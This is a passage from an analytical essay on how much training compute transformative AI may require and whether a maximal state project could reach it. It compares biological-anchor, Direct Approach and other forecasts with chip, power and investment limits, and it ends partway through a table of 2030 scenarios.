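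*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay defending a sharp and localised takeoff, gives a reason to expect something this large. It predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, based on a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. It cites the human brain as evidence that this is possible. By rough estimates, a brain performs about as much computation while a person grows up as the largest training runs of around 2020 used. If an algorithm could learn that efficiently, a requirement of 9 OOMs might drop to almost nothing.

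The brain is good evidence that large reductions in compute are possible, but weaker evidence about how researchers would achieve them. Evolution shaped the brain over a very long time before any individual started to learn, so the computation of one childhood may leave out most of what made the learning efficient. Researchers might also approach a brain-like algorithm through many partial successes. A new method is often worse than the old one at first, and if researchers take ten years to make it 100,000 times more efficient, the requirement will pass through the 5–7 range in about four years. That would be fast but still give a state time to mount a maximal project.

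The record of gradual progress doesn't rule out a jump either. The halving times that GATE reports are averages for particular benchmarks, and an average can include jumps. More importantly, they describe improvements to methods researchers already had. AI systems built before a fundamental insight don't benefit from it, so their steady improvement is little evidence of how close the insight is or how much compute it would save. After the insight, developers could apply it at once to all the hardware they had accumulated for the old methods. Gradual progress is therefore evidence against a jump, but weaker evidence than it would be if the new method had to develop from the old ones.

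How likely an overhang is therefore depends on a probability that the split at 5 and 7 doesn't provide. Let s be the chance that, if R is above 7, TAI arrives through a jump that skips the band. Suppose that developers spend up to the limit in the high case, and count the middle case and any gradual arrival from above it as arriving without an overhang. Then

P(overhang when TAI arrives) = P(R < 5) + s × P(R > 7).

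| Chance of a jump that skips the band (s) | 80% spread evenly, 20% beyond 12 | 50% spread evenly, 50% beyond 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 21% |
| 20% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 56% |
| 100% | 87% | 92% |

The seventh step of the argument takes s to be 100% or close to it, which turns a 13% chance of the middle case into an 87% chance of an overhang. If all progress is gradual, the same belief gives only a 33% chance of an overhang, all of it from the low case. An overhang is more likely than not only if s is above 31% for the forecaster who puts 20% of the probability beyond 12 OOMs, and above 41% for the forecaster who puts 50% there.

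A forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about current methods moves probability from the low case to the high case. This makes an overhang less likely unless s is 100%, because a requirement below 5 guarantees an overhang, while a requirement above 7 leads to one only through a jump. People who think TAI is far off therefore need more confidence in sudden insights to expect an overhang, however uncertain they are about R.

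## How likely is it that the requirement falls in so narrow a range?

The band from 5 to 7 OOMs above GPT-3 runs from about 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Forecasters haven't published a probability for exactly that range, but one can estimate it from their published medians, weights and spreads. Most of the estimates are between 6% and 16%, which is low enough to support the knife-edge argument's claim that the requirement is unlikely to fall in the band. The forecasts differ far more over how the remaining probability divides between the low case and the high case.

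### Six comparisons with biology

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra began with the amount of computation it took to produce one. This can be counted in several ways, so she used six comparisons, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. She gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which are estimates of how much computation it would take to train a network that computes about as much as a brain.

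As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is worth perhaps one operation. That makes 10^15 operations per second, though estimates run from 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra multiplied the figure by ten because artificial designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than evolved ones. A network of the usual kind that performs 10^16 operations per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With her central values, the training compute is then

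T = c × h × 1,700 × p^0.8,

where c is the number of operations per second of experience, p is the number of parameters and h is the horizon in seconds. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The last two terms, 1,700 and p^0.8, multiply to give the number of training examples, each of which is one horizon long.

When a model predicts the next word, each prediction can be checked immediately, so its horizon can be about a second. If a one-second horizon is enough for TAI, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, 7.3 OOMs more than GPT-3. With a horizon of a year, it gives 2 × 10^38 FLOP, 14.8 OOMs more than GPT-3. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

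Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution had selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods. She used the same formula to estimate the compute needed to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Assuming a one-hour horizon and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she got 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had built one.

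But developers may not need to wait years for feedback. They can train a model to imitate experts, or reward steps that people recognise as sensible. The model can then chain many short reasoning steps into a long plan. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes.

The table lists all six anchors, with the medians and weights that Epoch AI reports in its summary of Cotra's work.

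| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 4.5 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 8.5 | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 9.5 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 11 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 13.5 | 20% |
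| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 17.5 | 10% |
| All of the anchors are too low | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the only one with a median below the band. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 in total, barely more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A requirement near 10^24 would also have meant that existing systems were quite likely to be transformative already, which they plainly weren't.

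We can estimate the split by making the reasonable assumption that each anchor is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. In Cotra's model, parameters rise in proportion to computation, so an error of 1 OOM in the brain's computation becomes an error of 1.8 OOMs in the training compute. The combined curve has 49% of its probability below 10^35 FLOP, so its median is close to Cotra's actual median of roughly 10^35. About 4% of the probability falls below the band, 6% in it and 90% above it.

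Astral Codex Ten reports slightly different weights, 20% for the shortest horizons and 15% for the longest, which raise the band's probability to 7%. Standard deviations of 3 OOMs raise it to 8%. Astral Codex Ten also gives lower medians for the three neural network anchors (10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP). Those would raise the band's probability to 13%, but they would put about 63% of the total probability below 10^35 FLOP, which doesn't fit Cotra's median.

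A different view of the horizon would matter much more. If all the weight on neural networks went to a one-second horizon, the split would be 11% below the band, 23% in it and 66% above it. Anyone who accepts the rest of Cotra's model but thinks that word-by-word training is enough should therefore take the middle case seriously. Cotra warned that her numbers were still changing and that she hadn't settled many of the inputs.

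### When a model's writing passes for an expert's

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) doesn't use the brain at all. It estimates how much compute a language model would need before a human judge could no longer tell its scientific writing from an expert's. The link between compute and writing is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms add up to the gap between the model and a perfect predictor. That gap is also a measure of how much evidence each token gives a judge who is trying to tell the model's text from a person's. If the gap is half as large, an ideal judge needs about twice as much text.

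Epoch AI's central assumptions are that the model should fool a human judge for about 21,000 tokens, a few times the length of an ordinary scientific paper, and that people need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. The model must therefore fool an ideal judge for about 400 tokens. If being sure means odds of ten to one, the gap has to shrink to about 0.006. By the same law, GPT-3's gap is about 0.3, or 50 times as large. Reducing it to 0.006 takes about 10^34 FLOP if developers divide their compute well between parameters and data.

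Epoch AI treats such a figure as a soft upper bound. A model that can write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can probably do much of a scientist's thinking, but another model might do that thinking without imitating the papers as well, and a better training method might need less compute. Epoch AI therefore reduces the figure's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size, a fraction chosen by judgement. This turns 10^34 FLOP into about 10^31.4. Epoch AI also lowers the probability of requirements around or below 10^25 FLOP, because training runs had reached that size in 2023 without producing TAI.

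The method is less precise than it looks. Loss falls so slowly with compute that fooling the judge for ten times as long takes 6.5 OOMs more compute, over three times the width of the band. The exponents matter nearly as much. If α and β were both 0.05 higher, which is the standard deviation Epoch AI assigns to each, the estimate would drop from 10^34 to about 10^29. Combining the uncertainties gives a standard deviation of roughly 8 OOMs, or a little under 6 after the five-sevenths adjustment.

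These figures assume 2023 algorithms. Adding 1 OOM for three years of algorithmic progress converts them to R, which has a median of about 8.9. If we exclude everything below 10^25 FLOP, about 13% of the probability falls below the band, 14% in it and 73% above it. A different rule for the low end would change the 13% by several points but would hardly change the 14%, because a curve this wide is almost flat across any 2 OOMs.

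Matthew Barnett, who developed the Direct Approach with Tamay Besiroglu, set his own forecast a few OOMs below the method's output because the method gives an upper bound. His distribution is centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. That makes R about 9.5, with 7% of the probability below the band, 14% in it and 80% above it.

One of Barnett's critics, the commenter who had read the Direct Approach's estimate as about 10^35 FLOP, thought that estimate was too large, arguing that imitating people is a very inefficient way to train a powerful system and that developers would find something better. The commenter's most likely value was about 4 OOMs above GPT-4. With the same conversion for algorithms, that is an R of about 6.8, almost at the top of the band. With Barnett's standard deviation, the band would then contain 25% of the probability.

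### Five projects with a trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* in 2021 because he thought Cotra's distribution put too much probability on enormous requirements. He had tried different settings in her model and found that this disagreement affected the forecast more than any other. He described five things researchers might build with 10^35 FLOP and the ideas of 2020, rather than proposing new anchors.

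- OmegaStar is the brain-sized AlphaStar, with 10 million times as many parameters as the original. Training it on all 30,000 games in the Steam library would take about 10^34 FLOP. The rest would go on predicting text, images and video, and on conversations with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Users would build a library of functions from it, such as breaking a question into parts or checking a claim, and combine them into large "bureaucracies" that pursue a goal. Researchers would then breed the bureaucracies, keeping the best of 50,000 in each of 50,000 generations.
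- Crystal Nights is the attempt to evolve intelligent creatures. By Cotra's estimate for evolution, the researchers would have to be a million times as efficient as nature was. They could start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cost the creatures little, and breed for intelligence directly.
- Skunkworks is automated engineering. It spends a million times as much compute on each simulation, which makes the simulations much more detailed, and improves 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations.
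- Neuromorph starts with a scan of a human brain and fills in the missing detail at random. A simulated year costs about 10^25 FLOP, which leaves enough to try 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

Kokotajlo put the probability that all this would produce something transformative at 90%. His own reasoning led him to 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

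One reviewer liked the method of starting with an amount of compute and asking what could be done with it, but found the examples much less convincing. The reviewer objected that the examples describe how much compute goes in and leave the reader to assume that something remarkable comes out. With GPT-3's compute, for example, researchers could breed about 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, and nobody had shown why that would fail while 50,000 bureaucracies bred for 50,000 generations would succeed. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the results in more detail. He also said that he could have made much the same point with 6 extra orders of magnitude of compute, though not with 3, and had chosen 12 partly to avoid publishing a recipe for AGI.

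The reviewer's objection is strongest for Skunkworks, which might greatly speed up engineering without being a general intelligence. It is weaker against all five together, because they would fail for different reasons and only one has to work. Still, the list supports a high probability that R is below about 11.5 (the essay counts its 12 OOMs from 10^23 FLOP) but gives almost no evidence of how far below.

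### Whether 12 OOMs is evidence about 6

Another reviewer made this point, arguing that if someone shows how to do something with 10^12 dollars, we learn nothing about whether 10^6 dollars would be enough. The five projects need something like the whole 12 OOMs, so a reader who finds them convincing should add probability near 12 OOMs and leave the estimate for 6 unchanged. Since nobody could afford 12 OOMs any time soon, the essay would then give no reason to expect TAI earlier.

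Kokotajlo answered that raising the total probability of a range raises the probability of every part of it, other things being equal. Suppose we hear of a plan for a bridge and have no idea whether it will take 100 tons of steel or a billion. Then we learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The new bridge will almost certainly take less. We should take the probability we had given to larger amounts and spread it over all the smaller ones, including 100 tons, because we have no reason to put it all just below 450,000.

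Kokotajlo also drew the distribution of someone who accepts an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough but wants as little probability as possible on small requirements. It has 1% on needing 1 OOM, 2% on needing 2, 3% on needing 3 and so on, which still adds up to about 20% for 6 OOMs or fewer. He found this shape implausible because it makes 11 OOMs far more likely than 13, and nobody knows enough about AGI to justify such a steep drop.

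Another commenter replied that the bridge example assumes complete ignorance, and described cases where the low end stays where it was. Kokotajlo summed up the idea in a model with two independent unknowns: whether new ideas arrive soon and whether current methods scale. If new ideas arrive soon, TAI takes fewer than 7 OOMs. If they don't, but current methods scale, it takes 7 to 12. If neither is true, it takes more than 12.

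If the new ideas have a probability of 20% and the scaling of current methods has a probability of 60%, the three outcomes have probabilities of 20%, 48% and 32%. If the five projects then convince us that current methods do scale, the whole 32% moves to the middle outcome, which rises to 80%. The chance of needing fewer than 7 OOMs stays at 20%, because we have learned nothing about new ideas. Dividing the 32% between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would wrongly raise that chance to 29%.

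The arithmetic is right, but the model doesn't quite fit R. R assumes the algorithms of 2020 by definition, so a later idea lowers the compute developers need without changing R. The commenter gave some probability to small requirements because known methods might combine or scale surprisingly well. This reason avoids the problem, since R itself would be small if they did. A list of straightforward but gigantic projects is little evidence of whether they would.

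Kokotajlo replied that if current methods scale, they might need 2 OOMs or 10, not only somewhere from 7 to 12. He thought that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough should give at least 50% to 9 and perhaps 25% to 6. The commenter accepted that the probabilities at the low end should rise somewhat, though less than proportionally, and the two never settled how much.

The commenter is right about the logic, and Kokotajlo is probably right that most people's beliefs are too vague for the low end to stay exactly the same. The dispute hardly matters for the band. In the earlier example of a forecaster who goes from 50% to 80% within 12 OOMs, the band gets 13% under Kokotajlo's rule and 8% if the low end doesn't change.

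### An even spread and the case against anchors

Kokotajlo thinks the first 6 of his 12 OOMs should hold about as much probability as the last 6. If we spread his 90% evenly across the OOMs between GPT-3 and 10^35 FLOP, 39% falls below the band, 16% in it and 45% above it.

We spread probability over OOMs rather than FLOP because we don't know even the rough size of the requirement. Spreading it evenly over FLOP up to 10^35 would put 90% of the probability between 10^34 and 10^35, which is a very confident claim. An even spread over OOMs gives each tenfold range the same probability, whether it starts at 10^28 or 10^34. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over OOMs of effective compute rather than over years.

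An even spread still needs a lower and an upper limit, and the band's probability depends heavily on the upper one. The raw biological figures run from 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime to 10^41 for evolution, and Astral Codex Ten imagines a pessimist complaining that a gap of 17 OOMs barely constrains anything. Spreading the probability evenly over those 17 OOMs gives the band 12%, while a range of 30 OOMs would give it 7%.

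Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the anchors altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argues that the computation a brain or evolution used doesn't constrain what an artificial system will need, because it will use computation in a completely different way. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. Ships are getting larger and the moon travels through space, so he measures the moon and works out when ships will be that large. But a ship's size has nothing to do with whether it can reach space.

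Yudkowsky also doubted that a modest amount of extra compute can make up for missing ideas. *Bio Anchors*, an archived copy of Astral Codex Ten's essay, includes his challenge to play professional-level Go with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, which would reduce it by about that factor in a decade. In 2006, researchers were only starting to publish ways of training deep networks, so 16 times the compute probably wouldn't have been nearly enough. If the point carries over to AGI, the requirement with 2020 algorithms may be far larger than any anchor, or infinite.

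Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He argued that the anchors are useful because they limit the range of reasonable answers. That is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI is centuries away, but it doesn't show how likely the requirement is to fall in the band, since limits as far apart as 10^24 and 10^41 leave room for almost any distribution between them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with getting the importance of scaling right, but not the dates.

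If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters lose their main reason for centring their estimates on 10^35 FLOP, but that doesn't justify moving the centre to 10^30. He expects AGI earlier than Cotra does, so his objection isn't an argument for long timelines. It either flattens the distribution or moves probability towards requirements that can't be met without new ideas. In both cases, the requirement is still unlikely to fall within the band.

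### Which disagreements matter for the band

The table lists the estimates. The last column is the chance that R is in the band given that it is below 7, which means a maximal project would succeed.

| Belief about R | Below 5 | 5 to 7 | Above 7 | In the band if below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 4% | 6% | 90% | 61% |
| Cotra's model with a one-second horizon | 11% | 23% | 66% | 67% |
| Direct Approach | 13% | 14% | 73% | 51% |
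| Barnett | 7% | 14% | 80% | 67% |
| Barnett's critic, with Barnett's spread | 27% | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Kokotajlo, 90% spread evenly | 39% | 16% | 45% | 29% |
| Kokotajlo's least favourable shape | 15% | 13% | 72% | 46% |

(For the last row, the climb of one percentage point per OOM continues up to 12 OOMs, which gives 78% in total. Rounding makes some rows add up to 99% or 101%.)

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how likely the high and low cases are. Moving from her distribution to his takes 45 percentage points from the high case and adds 35 to the low case and 10 to the band. The argument over whether the low end should rise with the total affects the band's probability even less. An even spread of 80% over 12 OOMs and Kokotajlo's least favourable shape both give the band 13%, although the even spread gives the low case more than twice as much as Kokotajlo's shape does.

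The band becomes more probable only when someone's best guess moves close to it. This happens under two fairly ordinary opinions, either that short-horizon training is enough or that TAI needs about 4 OOMs more compute than GPT-4. People who hold either opinion can't call the middle case a coincidence, because they give it about a one in four chance.

For anyone deciding whether to pay for a maximal project, the last column matters more than the band's total probability. It shows the chance that ordinary scaling would have fallen short, given that a maximal project could succeed. For Cotra that chance is 61%, because she gives the band only 6% but the low case even less. Under Kokotajlo's even spread it is 29%, because so much of his probability lies below the band.

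## How many orders of magnitude could the largest possible project add?

The limits of 5 and 7 OOMs have been assumptions so far. Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) contains the closest published calculation, an estimate of how much larger than GPT-3 a training run could be. His figures allow almost 7 OOMs, though chip makers couldn't have supplied a project that large within a few years. Companies have since used up more than 3 of those OOMs. In late 2026, the largest possible project could probably add 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs to the largest known run, or about 1 OOM less if companies have trained bigger models in secret.

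### What a trillion dollars would have bought in 2020

Jones put the cost of GPT-3's compute at $5 million, with perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so he thought $1 billion for a larger model was entirely plausible. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. His upper figure was $1 trillion, about what the Apollo programme's share of GDP would have come to in 2020. He didn't think markets could invest that much in one model, but he thought a state could in principle.

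The calculation also depends on the price of compute. By Jones's figures, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, cost $10,000 and performed about 30 trillion operations per second. Spreading the whole price over one year of use gives about $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). A $1,000 gaming card could in theory perform 125 trillion operations per second, which would cut the price to about $25. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent that efficiency, and gave $25 only as a lower bound.

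The two factors add up as follows:

log10($1 trillion / $5 million) = log10(200,000) ≈ 5.3

log10($1,000 / $25) = log10(40) ≈ 1.6

The total is 6.9 OOMs, or a run of about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP. With $1 billion, the same method gives 3.9 OOMs. Jones's own, looser tally allowed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute for $1 billion and another factor of 1,000 for $1 trillion, which makes 6 OOMs.

Spending $1 trillion would add 5.3 OOMs on its own, and cheaper compute would raise that to 6.9. These figures are close to the 5–7 range, but that doesn't prove anyone derived the range this way, and both describe the same project at different compute prices. The knife-edge argument depends on the gap between how much compute companies would pay for and how much a maximal project would pay for. On Jones's figures, that gap is 3 OOMs at any given price, because $1 trillion is 1,000 times $1 billion. At the lower price,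 the band would run from 3.9 to 6.9 OOMs. A forecaster who spreads 80% probability evenly over 12 OOMs would give that band 20%, compared with 13% for the 5–7 range.

### Why nobody could have spent it

Jones considered several limits besides money, and the supply of chips matters most for a maximal project. The $5 million for GPT-3's chips was about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a trillion dollars would have paid for 500 years of sales at that rate. If Nvidia had doubled its output every year for three years and sold all of it to one project, the total would have been $28 billion, or 3.7 OOMs more than GPT-3. Cheaper compute might have added 1 more. The headroom achievable within a few years of 2020 was therefore probably between 4 and 5 OOMs.

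Later events support the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100, a data-centre chip first available in 2022, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second in training, under the central assumption of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If all 20 million had trained a single model for a year, the run would have used a million times as much compute as GPT-3's, or 6 OOMs more. Producing that much hardware took more than five years and an enormous investment boom.

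Data would also have been a problem. Since the data needed grows with the square root of compute, Jones expected a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to need about 10 trillion tokens. He wasn't worried, because the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. But by the same rule, a run 6.9 OOMs larger than GPT-3 would need about 850 trillion tokens, many times more than those books contain. Epoch AI thinks a lack of data probably won't stop scaling before 2030, partly because developers may get better at training on AI-generated text.

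Jones's other worries have turned out to matter less. He wasn't sure engineers could connect 500,000 V100s when GPT-3 had needed about 500, though he thought they could probably design algorithms around the problem. The largest data centre now has more than 30 times the computing power of those 500,000 chips. He also noted that OpenAI expected its scaling law to break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Developers have since trained models with hundreds of times the compute at which OpenAI expected the law to fail.

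Even so, the 100-fold larger projects Jones had expected did not appear, and nine months later he called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a model 10 times as large within 18 months, but thought a 100-fold increase was very unlikely in that time. He had assumed other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he did, but he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety.

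In the comments on Jones's post, Branwen explained that Google had not trained such a model because its two AI laboratories didn't believe in scaling. Google Brain wanted practical products, and DeepMind expected to assemble AGI piece by piece, guided by the brain. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it was betting on scale. Two years later, Branwen wrote that both laboratories at Google had moved enormously towards scaling. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years.

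### The largest known run

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run with a public compute estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 (3.2 OOMs more). Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their newest models, so larger runs may have taken place in 2026. If training compute kept growing fivefold per year after Grok 4, the largest run would now use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, leaving about 0.9 OOMs less headroom than there was above Grok 4.

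The trend may not have continued, however. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies have been using a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a very large run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller competitors, which gave other companies little reason to copy its size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

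The largest known training run used much less compute than existing machines could provide. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs the site could complete in a month. Twenty runs would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so this one site could almost have repeated Grok 4's training every month.

The price of a training run is a poor guide to how much larger the next one can be. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. These figures include only the share of the hardware's life used for training, but someone has to pay for all the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion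 and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 116,000 H100 equivalents, or nearly $6 billion worth of data centre. A run 100 times as large in the same time would need almost $600 billion worth.

Jones's method assigns the full cost of the hardware to a single year. By that method, $1 trillion would now buy a run about 630 times the size of Grok 4's. That is 2.8 OOMs, compared with 5.3 from money alone in 2020. A petaFLOPS-day now costs about $275 on this basis, down by a factor of 3.6 from Jones's $1,000 but still far above his $25. For the $25 figure, he assumed that the gaming card would use its tensor cores, circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks, but he left tensor cores out of his speed for the V100. Neither of his prices included buildings, power or networks.

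### What one company, all companies and a state could reach

The table converts hardware into training compute. It assumes that each H100 equivalent performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second and that training runs last 100 days, about as long as recent large runs. The last row instead assumes a nine-month run.

| Project | H100 equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above Grok 4 | OOMs above GPT-3 |
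|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, late 2026 | 1.1 million | 4.8 × 10^27 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| One leading company's machines, end of 2026 | 7 million | 3 × 10^28 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Five leading labs together, end of 2026 | 20 million | 8.6 × 10^28 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Every AI chip sold by the end of 2026 | 50 million | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| American state project with all the country's AI power in 2030 | 140 million | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3.5 | 6.7 |

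The largest site is Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. A training run that used the whole site for 100 days would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's.

A company that can train a model across several sites isn't limited to the compute at one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI expects its computing power to grow about fourfold again, to the 7 million in the table. OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to put all of it into one model. In 2025 it used about half its compute to run products, and with only the other half it could add 1.5 OOMs to Grok 4.

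The amount of compute a single company can use is still growing quickly. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Its power use tripled and its compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its compute per gigawatt rose by about a third each year. If that improvement continues, 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would run about 20 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI would then have as much compute as the five leading labs combined had a year earlier.

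Companies could go further by pooling their machines, but even taking over every AI chip on earth would add only 0.8 OOMs to what one company has. The five leading labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half the world's working total. The rest served cloud customers and smaller developers, and ran systems such as Instagram's recommendations. The table's figure of 20 million for the five labs assumes that their total grew three- to fourfold in 2026. The figure of 50 million for the world assumes that the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold, the rate that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports for total computing capacity over a year.

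A state wouldn't have much more money to spend than companies do. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP according to Epoch AI. Jones's Apollo-sized sum is now roughly what the industry spends every year, though that money is spread over many companies and uses. Even if the United States spent its entire GDP on AI, that would be only 33 times what the industry spends now, or 1.5 OOMs more. A state's main advantage is that it could order companies to stop most of what they're doing and use their chips for one model.

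Few states could do this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes traditional supercomputing powers such as Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputing, which large American companies dominate. China has far more resources than those countries, but a Chinese project would probably still start well behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

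### Power, chips and time

The last row of the table is based on electricity supply. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have about 100 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, about half of it in the United States. OpenAI ran about 900,000 H100 equivalents per gigawatt in 2025, and if efficiency keeps rising by a third each year, 50 gigawatts would run about 140 million. If the cost per H100 equivalent also falls by about a quarter each year, the hardware would cost around $2.5 trillion. A state willing to spend as it would in a war could plausibly afford that, especially since companies would already have paid for most of it. An emergency programme could build more power plants, but doubling the supply would add only 0.3 OOMs.

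A nine-month run is close to the longest that makes sense. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so past a certain length a developer would get a better model by starting later with better ones. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That source of growth could run out around 2027, and developers would then need more chips to keep compute growing at the same pace.

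As a share of chip supply, the largest training runs seem to have about as much room to grow as they did in 2020. Training Grok 4 over a year would take about 32,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 1% of the world's average quarterly sales in 2025. GPT-3 took the same share of Nvidia's sales. In both cases, a run 100 times as large would take a whole quarter's supply, though that supply is now much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chips alone came to 2 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

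Every AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to connect the two, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips anyone can buy. A state could outbid or overrule other customers within months, but new factories take years to build. A project that had to start soon would therefore get most of its chips by taking them from other uses.

Companies will also find it harder to keep raising their spending. Epoch AI reported that the five largest cloud and data-centre companies were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can still borrow, and a case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But leading labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once these labs have most of the chips, they could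 keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if total AI investment more than doubled every year. Investment could grow that fast from $1 trillion only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How the forecasts for 2030 compare

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 5.8 OOMs above GPT-3 and 2.6 above Grok 4. It projected that power would become the limiting factor first, followed by chip manufacturing. It also found that delays within training set a limit that money can't easily remove. Chips have to exchange results after each training step before the next can begin, so the delays add up however many chips there are. With current methods, they would cap a run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The lower figure is at the top of the band,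 7 OOMs above GPT-3.

The 2025 study of compute thresholds gives a range of investment. In its median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative one, disappointing progress holds it at $30 billion, and in the aggressive one, investors expect widespread automation and pay $1 trillion. The study first had $300 billion and $2 trillion in the median and aggressive scenarios, but Epoch AI cut both because the total demand for power would have been too high. Its assumptions about chips and the length of runs imply roughly these sizes:

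| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above Grok 4 | OOMs above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 4 × 10^28 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
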